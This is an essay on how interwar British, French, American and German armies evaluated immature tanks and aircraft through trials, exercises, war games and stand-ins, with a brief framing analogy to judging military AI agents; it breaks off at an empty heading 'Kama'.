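# How militaries judged early aircraft and tanks between the world wars, and what that implies for judging AI agents

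## What could aircraft and tanks do in 1918, and how could they be judged in peacetime?

Between the world wars, the armed forces of the industrial powers had to decide how far to rely on aircraft and tanks. Both had fought by 1918, both broke down often, and both were improving quickly. Murray and Millett observe in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) that in 1914 the armies and navies of the great powers were alike even in the size of their companies and the design of their cruisers. Over the next twenty-five years they developed different answers to the same problems, and some of those answers worked badly in the Second World War.

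Armed forces now face a similar decision about AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model with tools, a memory and a goal, which it pursues over many steps without a person dictating each one. Militaries have begun to use agents that still make mistakes, but each generation of models clearly outperforms the one before. An officer who judges agents by this year's errors can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who judges them by forecasts, much as officers did about the tank in 1920.

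### The machines of 1918 and of 1940

The British Mark V, a heavy tank that entered service in 1918, weighed 29 tons and carried a crew of eight behind armour up to 16 mm thick. Its 150-horsepower engine drove it at about 5 mph, and it had a range of about 45 miles. The first tanks, which the British sent into action in September 1916, had a speed of less than 3 mph and a range of about 23 miles, so range nearly doubled in two years.

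Wear limited tanks more than fuel did. Hugh Elles, who commanded the Tank Corps in France, estimated from engine records that a Mark V would run for about 200 miles before its driving wheels and bushes gave out, as Blaber recounts in *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (2015). The lighter Medium A might last 400 miles. In their notes, British Fourth Army staff estimated that heavy tanks could last three days in battle.

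The Battle of Amiens bore this out. On 8 August 1918 the British had 430 tanks in action, the most since the Battle of Cambrai the previous November. By 11 August they had 38 in action. The Tank Corps counted 193 machines as knocked out during the battle but handed 480 over for salvage, and Blaber thinks breakdowns and ditched tanks probably explain the difference. German guns also caused losses. On 29 September the 5th Tank Brigade sent 56 tanks forward, and 32 took direct hits.

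A staff officer could not judge the tank's worth from these numbers alone, because they also depended on how tanks were supplied, crewed, repaired and deployed. Factories under pressure to meet output targets were delivering tanks without spare parts. One battalion complained that many of its men could not find the simplest engine faults. The workshops returned more than 250 damaged tanks to the brigades in about two months, and one tank was shot out of action, salvaged and repaired three times in five weeks. Better operating practice, meaning the way crews handle and maintain a machine, would have put more tanks into battle with no change to the design. The attacks that autumn also used few tanks partly by choice. On 9 November the training schools held 205 tanks and the fighting brigades only 240, and Blaber argues that the Tank Corps was holding back men and machines to build a larger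 force for 1919.

The heavy bomber of 1918 was the Handley Page O/400, a twin-engined British biplane. It flew at just under 100 mph, had a range of roughly 700 miles and carried up to 2,000 lb of bombs. Britain's Independent Force bombed German towns and airfields from eastern France in the last five months of the war, and lost more aircraft in crashes than to the enemy.

By 1940 the figures were very different. Those below are rounded maxima under good conditions. Tanks could not go as far across country as on roads, and bombers had to carry lighter loads to fly farther.

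| Machine | In service | Top speed | Range | Protection or load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark V heavy tank (Britain) | 1918 | 5 mph | 45 miles | 16 mm armour |
| Vickers Medium Mark I tank (Britain) | 1924 | 15 mph | 120 miles | 6 mm armour |
| Panzer III medium tank (Germany) | 1940 versions | 25 mph | 100 miles | 30 mm armour |
| Handley Page O/400 bomber (Britain) | 1918 | 97 mph | 700 miles | 2,000 lb of bombs |
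| Vickers Wellington IC bomber (Britain) | 1940 | 235 mph | 1,200 miles with full load | 4,500 lb of bombs |

The tank had become five times as fast, and the bomber more than twice as fast with more than twice the load. Progress was uneven. The Vickers Medium of 1924 was faster than the Mark V but had far thinner armour, and Britain had already spent a large design budget on the Medium Mark D, which failed. The Panzer III had about five times the Vickers's armour but no more range. Tanks were still seriously unreliable. When the British 1st Armoured Division attacked on the Somme on 27 May 1940, it lost about 65 tanks to the enemy, and about 55 more broke down.

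A machine is immature when people already use it but its present performance is well below what it will reach within the planning period. Anyone buying such a machine needs to know both its level, meaning how well it works today, and its trajectory, meaning how its performance changes over time. These two considerations conflicted from the start. In 1918 the Tank Corps wanted the newest design and the manufacturers wanted fixed orders and long production runs, so factories were still making the obsolete Mark IV well into that year. Forecasts weren't much help to planners either. Tank deliveries in July 1918 were a third of what officials had predicted in March.

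### Why peacetime judgement was hard

The British military historian Michael Howard, who had fought as an infantry officer in Italy, compared the peacetime officer to a surgeon. *Two Lectures* (Murray, 2002) gives a version in which the surgeon must stop operating on living patients, spend twenty or thirty years reading books and practising on rubber dummies, and then return to the operating theatre. Nobody would be surprised if the results were poor. Howard made the comparison in "The Use and Abuse of Military History", a lecture to military professionals that *Michael Howard and the Historian's Craft* (Kitchen and Mitchell, 2022) dates to 1961.

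If anything, the comparison with a surgeon understates the difficulty, because an army's opponents, unlike a surgeon's patients, were preparing too. Nobody could be sure who those opponents would be, where the fighting would take place or what political conditions would govern it. Murray concludes that military leaders always get part of the answer wrong, and that the practical aim is to be less wrong than the enemy and then to adapt faster. Colonial campaigns and the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939 offered some evidence from real combat, but they involved far smaller forces than a war between great powers, and colonial opponents usually had few aircraft or anti-tank guns.

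Money was short as well. After 1918 Britain disbanded most of its tank units and kept five battalions. In the United States, full-scale rearmament began in 1938 for the Navy, in September 1939 for the Army's air arm and only in the summer of 1940 for the rest of the Army. Murray adds that American Army posts were so far apart that large exercises were hard to arrange. A small force has few machines to wear out in tests and few units to try a new organisation with, so its conclusions rest on small samples.

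Treaties then ruled out some kinds of evidence. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 forbade Germany to own tanks or military aircraft, so German officers had to study these weapons without having any. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship and aircraft carrier tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. A navy that built the wrong kind of carrier therefore could not easily correct the mistake by building more.

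New weapons also competed for men and money with units that already had work to do. The British army had an empire to garrison, the French army had an eastern frontier to hold, and the large navies had battle fleets in commission with officers trained to fight them. Advocates of a new weapon were asking for resources immediately in return for performance later. Murray also blames routine, since the daily business of running a peacetime service distracts its leaders from preparing for a war at some unknown date.

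### The ways of judging

Officers between the wars could judge aircraft and tanks by war experience, technical trials, exercises, war games, theory and reports on foreign forces, but each of these had gaps.

War experience was the only evidence that included an enemy who was trying to win. It could also show where warfare was heading. Murray argues that combined-arms tactics (infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft working together), submarine warfare, strategic bombing and even carrier warfare had all appeared in early form by November 1918. But war experience could not show how a tank of 1940 would perform, and the written records were less reliable than they looked. Kitchen and Mitchell relate that Howard, when he wrote his regiment's history, found that officers had often filled in unit war diaries long after the action and had written more about administration than fighting. Most armies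 also made little effort to use the evidence they had. Murray counts only two major studies of the lessons of 1914–18, one by the Germans and one by the American headquarters in France, and he thinks the armies that did look back tended to notice whatever agreed with their existing views.

A technical trial tests equipment under set conditions. Elles's estimate of 200 miles for the Mark V is similar evidence, since it was based on recorded engine hours averaged over a number of machines. Trials measure speed, load and wear, and other people can repeat them. A series of trials on successive models is the best available evidence of how a technology is developing. But trials don't show whether frightened crews can use the machine, whether fuel will arrive, or how the enemy will respond. A countermeasure is an opponent's weapon or method that reduces the value of a new technology, and trials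 normally include only the countermeasures the testers thought of.

An exercise is a practice battle between real units that do not fire live ammunition at each other. It exposes many problems that a trial leaves out, such as columns losing their way, orders failing to reach moving tanks, and vehicles blocking the roads, and an army can learn about them without killing anyone. Umpires must decide who has been hit, using rules that include an estimate of how effective each weapon is. If the rules make anti-tank guns deadly, the tanks will do badly, and an observer learns nothing new about the guns from that result. This limitation affects the tank exercises from which the British, French and American armies drew their conclusions. Units also often used stand-ins, such as dummy tanks, which helped commanders to practise a method but could not show how often the real vehicle would break down.

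War games, which simulate a campaign on a board or map under written rules, cost little and can include weapons that don't exist yet. The US Naval War College was playing out carrier battles before the Navy had an operational carrier. A two-sided game also has a thinking opponent, which most trials lack. But war games share a weakness with umpired exercises, because the rules determine the losses. They also leave out bad weather, exhausted crews and failed engines unless the designers write them in.

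Theory, meaning reasoned argument about how a weapon will change war, was the only method for thinking twenty years ahead, and trials and games depended on it for ideas worth testing. But reasoning alone could not show whether a theory was right. Murray judges that the American Army's theories of air war were largely impossible to prove until its forces were in combat. Even a sensible theory, if it can't be tested, can become doctrine (a force's official teaching on how it will fight and what each weapon is for) before anyone knows whether it is true.

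Finally, forces watched each other through attachés, training missions and intelligence reports. A foreign army might have tried something that one's own could not afford, and its purchases showed what it took seriously. But the observers' assumptions influenced what they reported. Pyke (2017) describes American reports from the 1920s on Japanese military aviation. A major 1928 report rated the Japanese air services' mechanics as poor, though it rated the civilians who helped them favorably, and it did not attribute the weakness to race. A handful of other reports blamed shortcomings on national character, and one claimed that the Japanese were not natural flyers. Training could correct poor mechanical work within a few years, but the explanations based on national character implied that the shortcomings were permanent.

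### Two errors and how to assess them

A military undervalues a technology when it expects less than the technology delivers in the war actually fought, and overvalues it when it expects more. Undervaluing gets most of the attention, as in the familiar story of cavalry generals who would not listen. Kuo (2021) objects that analysts too often study beneficial change and overlook innovation that weakens an army, such as the British development of formations made up almost entirely of tanks, which were to fight with virtually no help from other arms.

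The same army can overvalue the tank on its own and undervalue it alongside infantry and guns. Whether a judgement is right also depends as much on the date it refers to as on the tank's role. J. F. C. Fuller, a Tank Corps staff officer, dedicated *Tanks in the Great War* (1920) to the designers of "a machine destined to revolutionise the science of war". That was a defensible forecast for 1940, but an army that took it as advice to buy a large fleet in 1920 would have filled its depots with tanks that moved at walking pace and wore out in 200 miles. A sceptic who dwelt on those 200 miles was right about the tanks of 1920 but could still be badly wrong about how much tanks would improve.

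People who know how a war turned out are tempted to judge the preparations for it by the result. An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, uses the term "future-war-itis" for working backward from the result of the next war to a simple lesson about who had learned properly before it. Murray has a similar worry about his fellow historians. Those who start from the German breakthrough on the Meuse in 1940 can easily find the decisions that led to it, but they tend to leave out the arguments, accidents and abandoned alternatives that the participants had to deal with.

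We therefore have to judge a verdict from the 1920s or 1930s against both what happened and what people could have known at the time. If we looked only at the outcome, we would give credit for lucky guesses. What people could have known includes whatever they could have learned from trials, war games and exercises within their means, because otherwise we would excuse a staff that never looked for evidence.

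## What did the British, French and American armies conclude from tank trials?

Between 1925 and 1941 the British, French and American armies tested tanks in the field and drew official conclusions from the results. A disappointing exercise could mean several things. If tanks broke down or got stuck in mud, the army needed better machines. If they ran well but their commanders lost touch with them, it needed better methods and more practice. If they worked, but only for a kind of war the government did not expect to fight, better designs or tactics would not have justified the expense. Officers often failed to distinguish between these findings, and historians still disagree about which one held British armour back.

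Britain tested earliest and most often. In September 1925 the army held its first army-level manoeuvres since 1913. One side carried infantry forward in lorries but unloaded them seven to ten miles short of their starting line, so they arrived too late. The other sent a tank battalion on a 30-mile march round the enemy's flank, but its infantry failed to pin down the enemy, which withdrew. Neither failure was mechanical. Basil Liddell Hart, a retired captain and leading military journalist, blamed the tanks' poor showing mainly on missing or misused wireless, according to Clark's *Radio to Free Europe* (1998), a thesis on tank radio.

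The machines were not ready for mass production either. When the army showed its vehicles to members of the government in November 1926, the correspondent of *The Times* judged everything mechanised on display either experimental or obsolete.

### The Experimental Mechanised Force, 1927–28

General Sir George Milne, who became the army's professional head in February 1926, wanted a trial force of all arms, not just tanks. Fuller turned down the command because he would also have had to run an infantry brigade and a garrison, and the War Office would not give him extra staff. Colonel Robert Collins, a light infantryman, took over instead at Tidworth, on Salisbury Plain. The War Secretary, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, gave the date as 1 May 1927 (Hansard, 1927). The War Office's announcement, printed in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Experiments* (1927), listed a tank battalion, an armoured car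 company, artillery, engineers, signallers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns. The tank battalion had three companies, each with three sections of five tanks.

That September the force fought the 3rd Infantry Division and a cavalry brigade, starting about 35 miles away. Both sides had aircraft. The division had to capture high ground near Andover. Collins's fastest vehicles dodged the cavalry patrols, covered 40 miles and seized the bridges that the rest of the force needed. His armoured cars then stopped the head of the division's column while low-flying aircraft attacked it and tanks struck its flank.

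The mechanised force camped for the night, but the division kept marching. Collins's scouts saw the division move but had no wireless, so they sent a motorcyclist. The motorcycle broke down, and half the column had crossed the River Avon before Collins heard. The next day part of the division reached its objective and won the exercise, although Collins had surrounded it and was counter-attacking.

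Spectators judged the outcome differently. In an earlier exercise, a small armoured force had swept round an infantry division and attacked it from behind, and *The Times* had found the lesson almost too obvious to discuss. Clark, drawing on press reports, treats the whole season as a triumph for mobile warfare and mentions only the flank attack on the 3rd Division. Under the terms of the exercise, the infantry had won because the mechanised force stopped for the night and could not pass a message. Both were faults of method that practice and radios could correct.

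The officers involved saw both strengths and weaknesses in the tanks. Major-General John Burnett-Stuart, who commanded the victorious infantry division, said that the army should now regard the tank as the main arm on the battlefield. Collins emphasised his vehicles' vulnerability to artillery and anti-tank guns. Early in 1928 the General Staff criticised the force for poor coordination and for attacking without enough supporting fire. Sir Ernest Swinton, a former official war correspondent on the Western Front, watched the August training and concluded that tanks would do the fighting in flat, open country. He said in the New Zealand Herald's *Mechanised Warfare* (1927) that warfare in mountains and forests would stay as it was.

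In 1928 the force had 280 vehicles of fifteen different designs. It performed for the King and Members of Parliament, but its tanks kept getting stuck in soft ground, and the army split it up for smaller exercises. In joint exercises that autumn, infantrymen became sluggish and demoralised once they moved beyond the cover of their own anti-tank weapons, and some units did not reach their objectives. Umpires could set rules for the effect of a tank's gun, but the infantrymen's reaction was their own, so it is some of the better evidence from the trials of how tanks affected people.

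The army dispersed the force that winter. Worthington-Evans told the Commons that it had "fulfilled its purpose" and that two new groups of mechanised units would extend the experiment (Hansard, 1928). Asked how its cost compared with that of other forces, he said he could not make the comparison in a parliamentary answer. Clark thinks the real motive was to restore morale in the cavalry and infantry and to placate their advocates. The official reason had some basis, though, since the army lacked the light tanks that Milne wanted for the next experiment and did assemble another tank formation in 1931. But the army also lost two training seasons to the pause, during which tanks mostly went back to practising infantry support.

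Charles Broad, a tank officer, wrote up the lessons in a provisional War Office manual of March 1929, which officers called the Purple Primer after its cover. He told readers to keep an open mind, since equipment and tactics were still changing. He gave five pages to armoured brigades attacking on their own and half a page to attacks alongside infantry and cavalry. He also warned that armoured units needed a separate supply system for fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and would lose many tanks if they attacked a prepared defence head-on without covering fire.

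### Radio and the tank brigade of 1931

A tank battalion spread over several miles needed orders faster than a motorcyclist could carry them. The 1926 allotment gave a battalion only four wireless sets, which linked its headquarters to its three companies. Within a company, commanders had to use visual signals or climb out of their tanks to talk.

Radio sets of this period used amplitude modulation, which carries a voice by varying the strength of the radio wave. Sparks from the engine and static from the tracks also varied it, so receivers could not separate the noise from the speech. Sets operating close together jammed each other too. The infantry version of the set in the Vickers tanks weighed 157 pounds and had a range of about three miles. Morse worked over longer distances, so in 1928, when the force had enough sets (150) to experiment properly, operators mostly sent Morse.

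The army had also bought its radios at an unlucky time. The design was ready in February 1924, just as Guglielmo Marconi's experiments were proving the value of shorter wavelengths, and the army spent nearly £75,000 on this family of sets between 1925 and 1928. A short-wave set needed less power and a smaller aerial, and suffered less interference. Marconi's company had one for tanks by 1930, but it could not communicate with the existing sets, so it was useless unless the army bought it in quantity. The army announced that it would put a radio in every tank by 1931, but the Treasury refused the money. Clark blames senior officers' lack of appreciation for radio, but this refusal suggests that they wanted more sets than they could afford.

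Methods of using wireless improved faster than the sets themselves. In *War Thrills*, a newspaper account of exercises on Salisbury Plain in 1929, an Australian general described a mock battle between 100 tanks commanded by wireless. In 1931 Broad commanded a brigade of three mixed battalions of medium and light tanks, with a battalion of machine-gun carriers standing in for light reconnaissance tanks. He had enough of the old wireless sets for most company and section commanders, and he reduced the necessary orders to codes of one or two letters, which crews could send by flag, Morse or voice. Because crews knew the short list of possible messages, they could recognise one through heavy static.

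After two weeks of training, the brigade held its formation through a bank of fog as the Army Council, the War Office's governing board, watched. Major-General Charles Gwynn wrote that in earlier years tanks had needed a rigid programme, and that when events went beyond it their commanders lost control and charged off on their own. *The Times* reported that the tanks now seemed to move independently but followed a single design. The wireless sets were much the same as before, so this was strong evidence that poor methods had caused the earlier failures of control.

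It was much weaker evidence about fighting. Broad had no supporting infantry or artillery, and umpires had little to judge when tanks drove in formation past an audience. Admirers tended to draw stronger conclusions from the season. Liddell Hart, in *Infantry Obsolete*, saw in it a contrast between "modern mobility and hopeless immobility". A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) thought the mechanised units had performed outstandingly in the manoeuvres of 1930 and 1931. Late in 1933 the War Office made the Tank Brigade permanent under Percy Hobart, another tank officer.

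The army did not follow up on radio to the same degree. A new short-wave set appeared in 1935, but few were issued. In 1936, some tank units went back to visual signals because they lacked radios, after the army had sent much of its newer equipment to the Mediterranean during the Abyssinian crisis.

### The Mobile Force of 1934

From 18 to 21 September 1934 the army tested the kind of large, all-arms armoured formation that Milne had wanted in 1927. Major-General George Lindsay, a former inspector of the Royal Tank Corps, combined the Tank Brigade with motorised infantry, armoured cars, artillery and supply units. The force had 240 tanks and 760 other vehicles. The division was improvised, and Lindsay and Hobart had fallen out badly.

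Early in the exercise, enemy aircraft found the columns. The umpires ruled that air attacks had destroyed much of the force, and this estimate decided the exercise. The rest withdrew without reaching its objective. Liddell Hart later complained that the directing staff had set conditions that were unfair to the Mobile Force.

Another exercise that year helps to show what had gone wrong. Liddell Hart's *Tanks Come Home* describes the Tank Brigade withdrawing through enemy territory. The brigade moved openly in one direction by day, hid in woodland, then drove through the night on a long circuit to a new hiding place. Its medium tanks covered about 100 miles in 24 hours and its light tanks 130, averaging only one mile an hour less by night than by day. Hostile aircraft searched the west of England for hours without finding the brigade.

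This exercise suited the tanks because they only had to escape, and Liddell Hart was biased in their favour. But the comparison suggests that Lindsay's force suffered more from its size, its long column of support lorries and its movement in daylight than from any weakness in the tank. At the 1935 manoeuvres the army accepted that a mobile force should keep its support units small.

Clark says that army leaders took the September exercise as proof that a mobile armoured force was impracticable, and that Field Marshal Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, Milne's successor, disbanded the force. Montgomery-Massingberd was less hostile in his decisions that autumn than this implies, since in October he chose to build a mechanised Mobile Division in place of the cavalry division he had planned for a continental field force. But the division was not formed until November 1937, and it lost one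 of its best-qualified advocates because of the exercise. The army posted Lindsay to Calcutta in 1935, and he took no further part in developing armoured doctrine.

### The case for caution

An officer in the 1920s could accept from these trials that tanks worked and still oppose buying many of them. British Cabinet policy supported him. In August 1919 ministers told the armed forces to assume that they would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force for one. Their main duty was to garrison the empire. Megargee, in *The Army Before Last* (2000), shows that the Cabinet chose this rule to control spending, without studying foreign affairs in detail, but he thinks it made sense for most of the decade because Britain faced no major threat.

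The British army's budget shrank every year until 1932, even though Britain had acquired new territories to police in the Middle East. In 1922 a government committee proposed cutting 50,000 men, arguing that tanks and aircraft would reduce the need for troops, though tanks had not yet replaced any. The War Office replied that the committee also wanted to cut the support services that kept those weapons working.

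The empire also needed an army that could fight almost anywhere. Heavy tanks suited to breaking through a defended front in Europe had little use on a mountain frontier or in a colonial town, but some officers saw a role for light armour there. Montgomery-Massingberd wrote from India in 1921 that tracked vehicles would help with internal security and on the Afghan border, where the army was short of camels and mules.

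The tanks also had trouble with soft ground, and every armoured unit needed recovery and repair teams. The thinly armoured Vickers Medium was still a mainstay in 1936, and a large order in 1927 would only have added more of them. A small experimental force, renewed as designs improved, was a reasonable way to learn without paying for obsolete vehicles.

The tank officers knew that anti-tank guns were the most serious tactical reason for caution. Broad wrote that a gun on the ground would always be more powerful than one mounted in a tank, and easier to aim than a gun fired on the move. Defenders could also hide it. Umpired exercises could not show how many tanks would survive an attack on such guns.

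The grounds for this caution changed in March 1932, when the Cabinet dropped the ten-year assumption. The Chiefs of Staff had attacked it in their review for that year, after Japan moved into Manchuria. Generals could no longer treat a European war as outside their planning period. Governments still put air defence first, and Neville Chamberlain's government decided to send a large army to France only in 1939. British armour therefore lacked a mission because of Cabinet decisions, which no exercise on Salisbury Plain could have overturned.

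### Did cavalrymen hold back the tank?

Fuller and Liddell Hart gave a simpler explanation. Fuller wrote of a "cavalry ring" that opposed mechanisation. David Low's cartoon character Colonel Blimp, a stupid old reactionary, fixed the image in popular culture. Low invented him partly in response to a cavalry officer's letter to *The Times*. In 1958 the American scholar Edward Katzenbach used the horse cavalry as an example of how armed forces in general resist new technology.

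Historians who went to the archives largely rejected this account. Robert Larson found reactionary cavalrymen but no bitter opposition that stopped mechanisation. David French, in a 2003 article on the cavalry, blamed the delay on lack of money. J. P. Harris, in *Men, Ideas and Tanks* (1995), gave the General Staff more credit and criticised the tank enthusiasts for expecting too much from tanks on their own. Evans, in *The British Cavalry 1920–1940* (2011), found that the cavalry neither slowed nor advanced the army's mechanisation, and that when it asked to mechanise, it did so with zeal. According to the veterans' testimony he used from the Imperial War Museum's collection, many cavalry officers took a casual attitude to their profession, which tank officers mistook for resistance to change. Longer-serving officers tended to favour modernisation, while the fashionable young men of the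 1920s and 1930s were the most attached to horses.

Alaric Searle revisited the question in a 2023 article in Nuova Antologia Militare's *Storia Militare Contemporanea*. His main evidence comes from a 1926 War Office committee, chaired by Montgomery-Massingberd, that was to decide how much cavalry the army needed. The committee sent a questionnaire to 52 officers, 33 of them cavalrymen. It told them to assume that a continental war was extremely improbable and that no cavalry formation would include tanks, because nobody knew how tanks would develop. Seventeen respondents wanted to keep the cavalry division at its existing strength, six would have replaced three of its regiments with armoured cars or machine guns, and four thought the division unnecessary. One general called his opponents tank maniacs, while Lindsay argued for a cavalry division without horses.

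The committee reported in January 1927 that cavalrymen should carry either a sword or a lance as well as a rifle. To spare the horses, it suggested moving some equipment to other transport and recruiting lighter men. It accepted that machines would replace horses some day, but not yet. Searle points out that French does not mention this committee.

The report was written before Collins's force existed, which weakens any claim that the cavalry misread the trials. The first trial season did not change the policy much. In March 1928, according to the Auckland Star's *New Warfare* (1928), Worthington-Evans told the Commons that the War Office did not mean tanks to replace the shock tactics of the cavalry. In the same speech he announced that two cavalry regiments would convert to armoured cars.

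Searle's stronger argument, in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, is that British armoured doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935, when the army suppressed a new tank training manual and decided to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. In his Nuova Antologia Militare article, he adds that this compromise delayed a balanced armoured force and left the army with too many thinly armoured, under-gunned light tanks when war began.

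Evans and Searle can both be largely right. Evans mostly shows what cavalrymen thought and how they behaved when they received vehicles, while Searle shows what the army lost by preserving their regiments. An institution can willingly accept a new machine and still insist on a version that fits its existing units. Lack of money explains why Britain had few tanks in 1935, but it doesn't explain as well why the army later put so much effort into light tanks. Kuo argues that British armour innovation itself did harm by taking resources from traditional capabilities.

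### France

In 1920 the French army placed its tanks under the infantry. It had thousands of Renault light tanks left from the war, which made new purchases hard to justify, and it spent heavily on frontier fortifications from 1930. The tank regulations of about 1930 treated tanks as extra support that commanders lent to the infantry for a particular attack. Infantry and artillery set the pace, and the tanks had to stay close enough for both to support them.

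In 1932 the French army assembled an experimental mechanised detachment at Mailly camp in Champagne, including prototypes of the heavy Char B. Infantry leaders concluded that such a force could not attack an organised defensive front alone. This was sound in 1932, and Broad had written much the same in his manual. But the French infantry treated it as a reason to keep tanks supporting foot soldiers, though the trial could equally have justified giving the armoured force its own infantry and guns. France did not form its first armoured division built around heavy tanks until 1940.

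The French cavalry went further because its mission required speed. It expected to move into Belgium ahead of the main armies, find the Germans and delay them. General Maxime Weygand, who headed the army in the early 1930s, backed its mechanisation, and by 1935 it had a permanent light mechanised division that combined tanks, armoured cars, lorried infantry and artillery. The British were still experimenting. At that year's manoeuvres, according to the newspaper report *Mechanised Units*, the Army Council was testing a fully motorised infantry brigade, whose three rifle battalions each had 52 machine guns and four mortars. The British were still only planning new divisions that would include a tank battalion to help the infantry attack.

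### The United States, 1920–40

As O'Donnell explains in *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization* (2025), the National Defense Act of 1920 put American tanks under the infantry, which reinforced the idea that they existed to support riflemen. Congress made this decision before the army had tested the alternatives. American tank troops had fought in borrowed French Renaults in 1918. The light tanks that followed weighed about seven tons, moved at 5.5 mph, overheated easily and were very noisy.

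Dwight Davis, the Secretary of War, saw the British mechanised force in 1927 and ordered an American one. It assembled at Fort Meade, Maryland, in July 1928 and drove 42 miles to Upper Marlboro with 1,100 men and 240 vehicles in a column eight miles long. Its tanks were of wartime design and almost certain to fail. They broke down repeatedly, and the army dissolved the force after about three months. The trial gave the army useful practice in moving a motorised column but almost no evidence about modern tanks, since the force had hardly any. A board of officers understood this and recommended a permanent mechanised force with new equipment.

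That force began work at Fort Eustis, Virginia, in late 1930 under Colonel Daniel Van Voorhis. In 1931, before it had much new equipment to test, General Douglas MacArthur, the Chief of Staff, broke it up and told each branch to mechanise itself. He judged that the force had no mission of its own, though no trial had shown that a separate force could not work. Money was short in the Depression, and the infantry and cavalry both objected to a new branch that would compete for their funds and men.

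The cavalry took over part of the force. Since the law gave tanks to the infantry, the cavalry called its own tanks "combat cars". Mechanisation went slowly because the cavalry's chiefs were trying to hold together a branch that disagreed about horses. O'Donnell argues that uncertainty about what tanks were for affected their design. The designers of the M1 and M2 light tanks put speed ahead of armour and firepower, and crews of the later M3 Stuart were outmatched by German Panzer IIIs and IVs in North Africa. In July 1940, after the German victory in France, the army created an Armored Force that took mechanised units from the infantry and cavalry.

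### The umpires of 1941

The American army succeeded with radio in these years. Clark reports that it reached North Africa in 1942 with frequency-modulated sets, which carry speech by varying the frequency of the wave and so avoid most of the engine noise that had troubled the British. The army's largest exercises encouraged it to make a worse judgement about anti-tank guns.

In September 1941 about 400,000 soldiers took part in manoeuvres in Louisiana, and in November the US Army held another large exercise in the Carolinas. Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, who directed both, believed that guns should stop tanks, because it was wasteful to use an expensive tank to destroy another when a gun at a fraction of the price could do the job. The umpires' rules favoured his view. A gun in position could knock out tanks at a distance, but tanks could eliminate the gun only by overrunning it, although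 in real combat they could also destroy it from long range.

Under these conditions armoured divisions lost heavily whenever they drove into prepared guns. Some of the losses exposed a real mistake. Commanders often sent tanks forward without infantry or artillery, and German gunners would later punish British and American tank units for doing the same. But the number of tanks lost was weak evidence of how well guns would do in battle, because the rule barred tanks from using one of their main ways of fighting guns.

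The War Department acted at once, ordering a new centre in late November to train anti-tank units. In December it renamed its anti-tank battalions tank destroyer battalions and made them independent of the other branches. By 1943 it had more than a hundred. Their doctrine was to wait in reserve, then rush to meet massed tank attacks. German armour seldom attacked American troops in large numbers after early 1943, and commanders mostly used the tank destroyers as extra artillery or to support infantry. The army abolished the force soon after the war.

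## How did the German army judge tanks it was forbidden to own?

Unlike the American umpires of 1941, German officers in the 1920s had no real tanks to watch. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines, and limited its army to 100,000 men. The historian Ian Johnson argues in War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* that these bans only strengthened the high command's belief that it had to rearm with modern technology. Until Hitler cast off the treaty in the mid-1930s, officers had to judge tanks using experience from the last war, dummies, war games, foreign reports and a few secret prototypes.

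General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded this small army, the Reichswehr, from 1920 to 1926, set up 57 committees to study the First World War. He asked them for short answers to four questions, which Murray quotes. What situations had arisen that nobody had considered before the war? How well had pre-war views dealt with them? What new guidelines had come from the use of new weapons? Which problems raised by the war still had no solution? The last question was especially useful for an immature weapon, because officers had to list what nobody yet knew how to do.

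Murray thinks these studies gave the army the basis of its later combined-arms doctrine, but that the Germans had no interest in the strategic lessons of 1914–18 and repeated almost every strategic mistake. *The Enigma of German Operational Theory* (Vardi, 2008), a doctoral thesis based on German army files, is harsher. It argues that officers never questioned their belief that the purpose of a campaign was to surround and annihilate the enemy's army. A committee could answer all of Seeckt's questions without examining that belief, because he had asked about methods and weapons.

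Seeckt also wanted practical experience. The Reichswehr tried out motor transport in an exercise in the Harz mountains, and in a report dated 8 January 1922 he approved the exercise's conception and leadership but wrote that much remained unclear about how to use motor vehicles in battle. He ordered every staff and independent command to study the report and hold lectures on it. The army was outnumbered by the French and their eastern allies and hoped mobility would make up some of the difference. In April 1922 it posted Captain Heinz Guderian, later a famous tank commander, to the motor transport inspectorate, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare.

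### How a stand-in exercise works

Murray writes that between 1919 and 1932, German troops covered cars with plywood to represent tanks and used motorcycles to represent aircraft. Guderian recalled in *Achtung – Panzer!* (1937) that in some units, soldiers had to push or carry canvas mock-ups towards the infantry and guns. The mock-ups looked comical and did nothing to persuade the other arms to change their tactics.

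An exercise with dummy tanks needs a question that the dummies can help to answer, such as how infantry can keep up with a tank attack. The directing staff first set the imaginary tank's speed, its range and the width of front that a company covers, and the drivers keep to those limits. Suppose the tanks move at 10 mph and the infantry march at 2.5 mph. On a five-mile advance the tanks arrive after half an hour and the infantry after two hours, so the commander has to deal with a ninety-minute gap. He might put some infantry in lorries, hold back some of the tanks, or move his guns forward early. He sends his orders by whatever means he would have in war. Umpires rule on losses, the officers discuss what went wrong, and the staff can change one condition and repeat the exercise.

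The ninety-minute gap depends only on the two speeds, so the commander would face the same problem with real tanks. Many of the mistakes would be the same too, because the roads, messengers and officers are real. A stand-in can also represent a tank that nobody has built yet, just as British airmen later practised interception with simulated radar plots. British officers working with the Vickers Medium had to make an effort to see past faults specific to that tank.

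But a dummy tank built on a car gives little evidence about breakdowns. A heavy tank strains its engine and tracks in ways a car does not, so a column of plywood tanks can finish a march on which many real ones would break down. A car also gets stuck on ground that a tank would cross, which makes the tank look worse than it is. Plywood gives no evidence about armour or losses, and dummies don't frighten anyone. The British infantry who became demoralised in the exercises of 1928 were facing real tanks. A German soldier watching his comrades push a canvas box could learn nothing about how he would react to one.

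War games were another substitute. Every student at the Kriegsakademie, the army's staff college, had to learn to plan and run one, according to Wong in *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*. Units from battalion upwards played them because they lacked the money and men for field exercises. The Truppenamt, the office that did the work of the banned General Staff, ran larger studies with up to 300 officers. One in 1931 covered a war against France and Czechoslovakia, and two in 1932 covered a campaign against Poland. General Ludwig Beck, who became chief of staff in the 1930s, used games with experienced officers to test the main principles of a new manual he was preparing.

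### Kama

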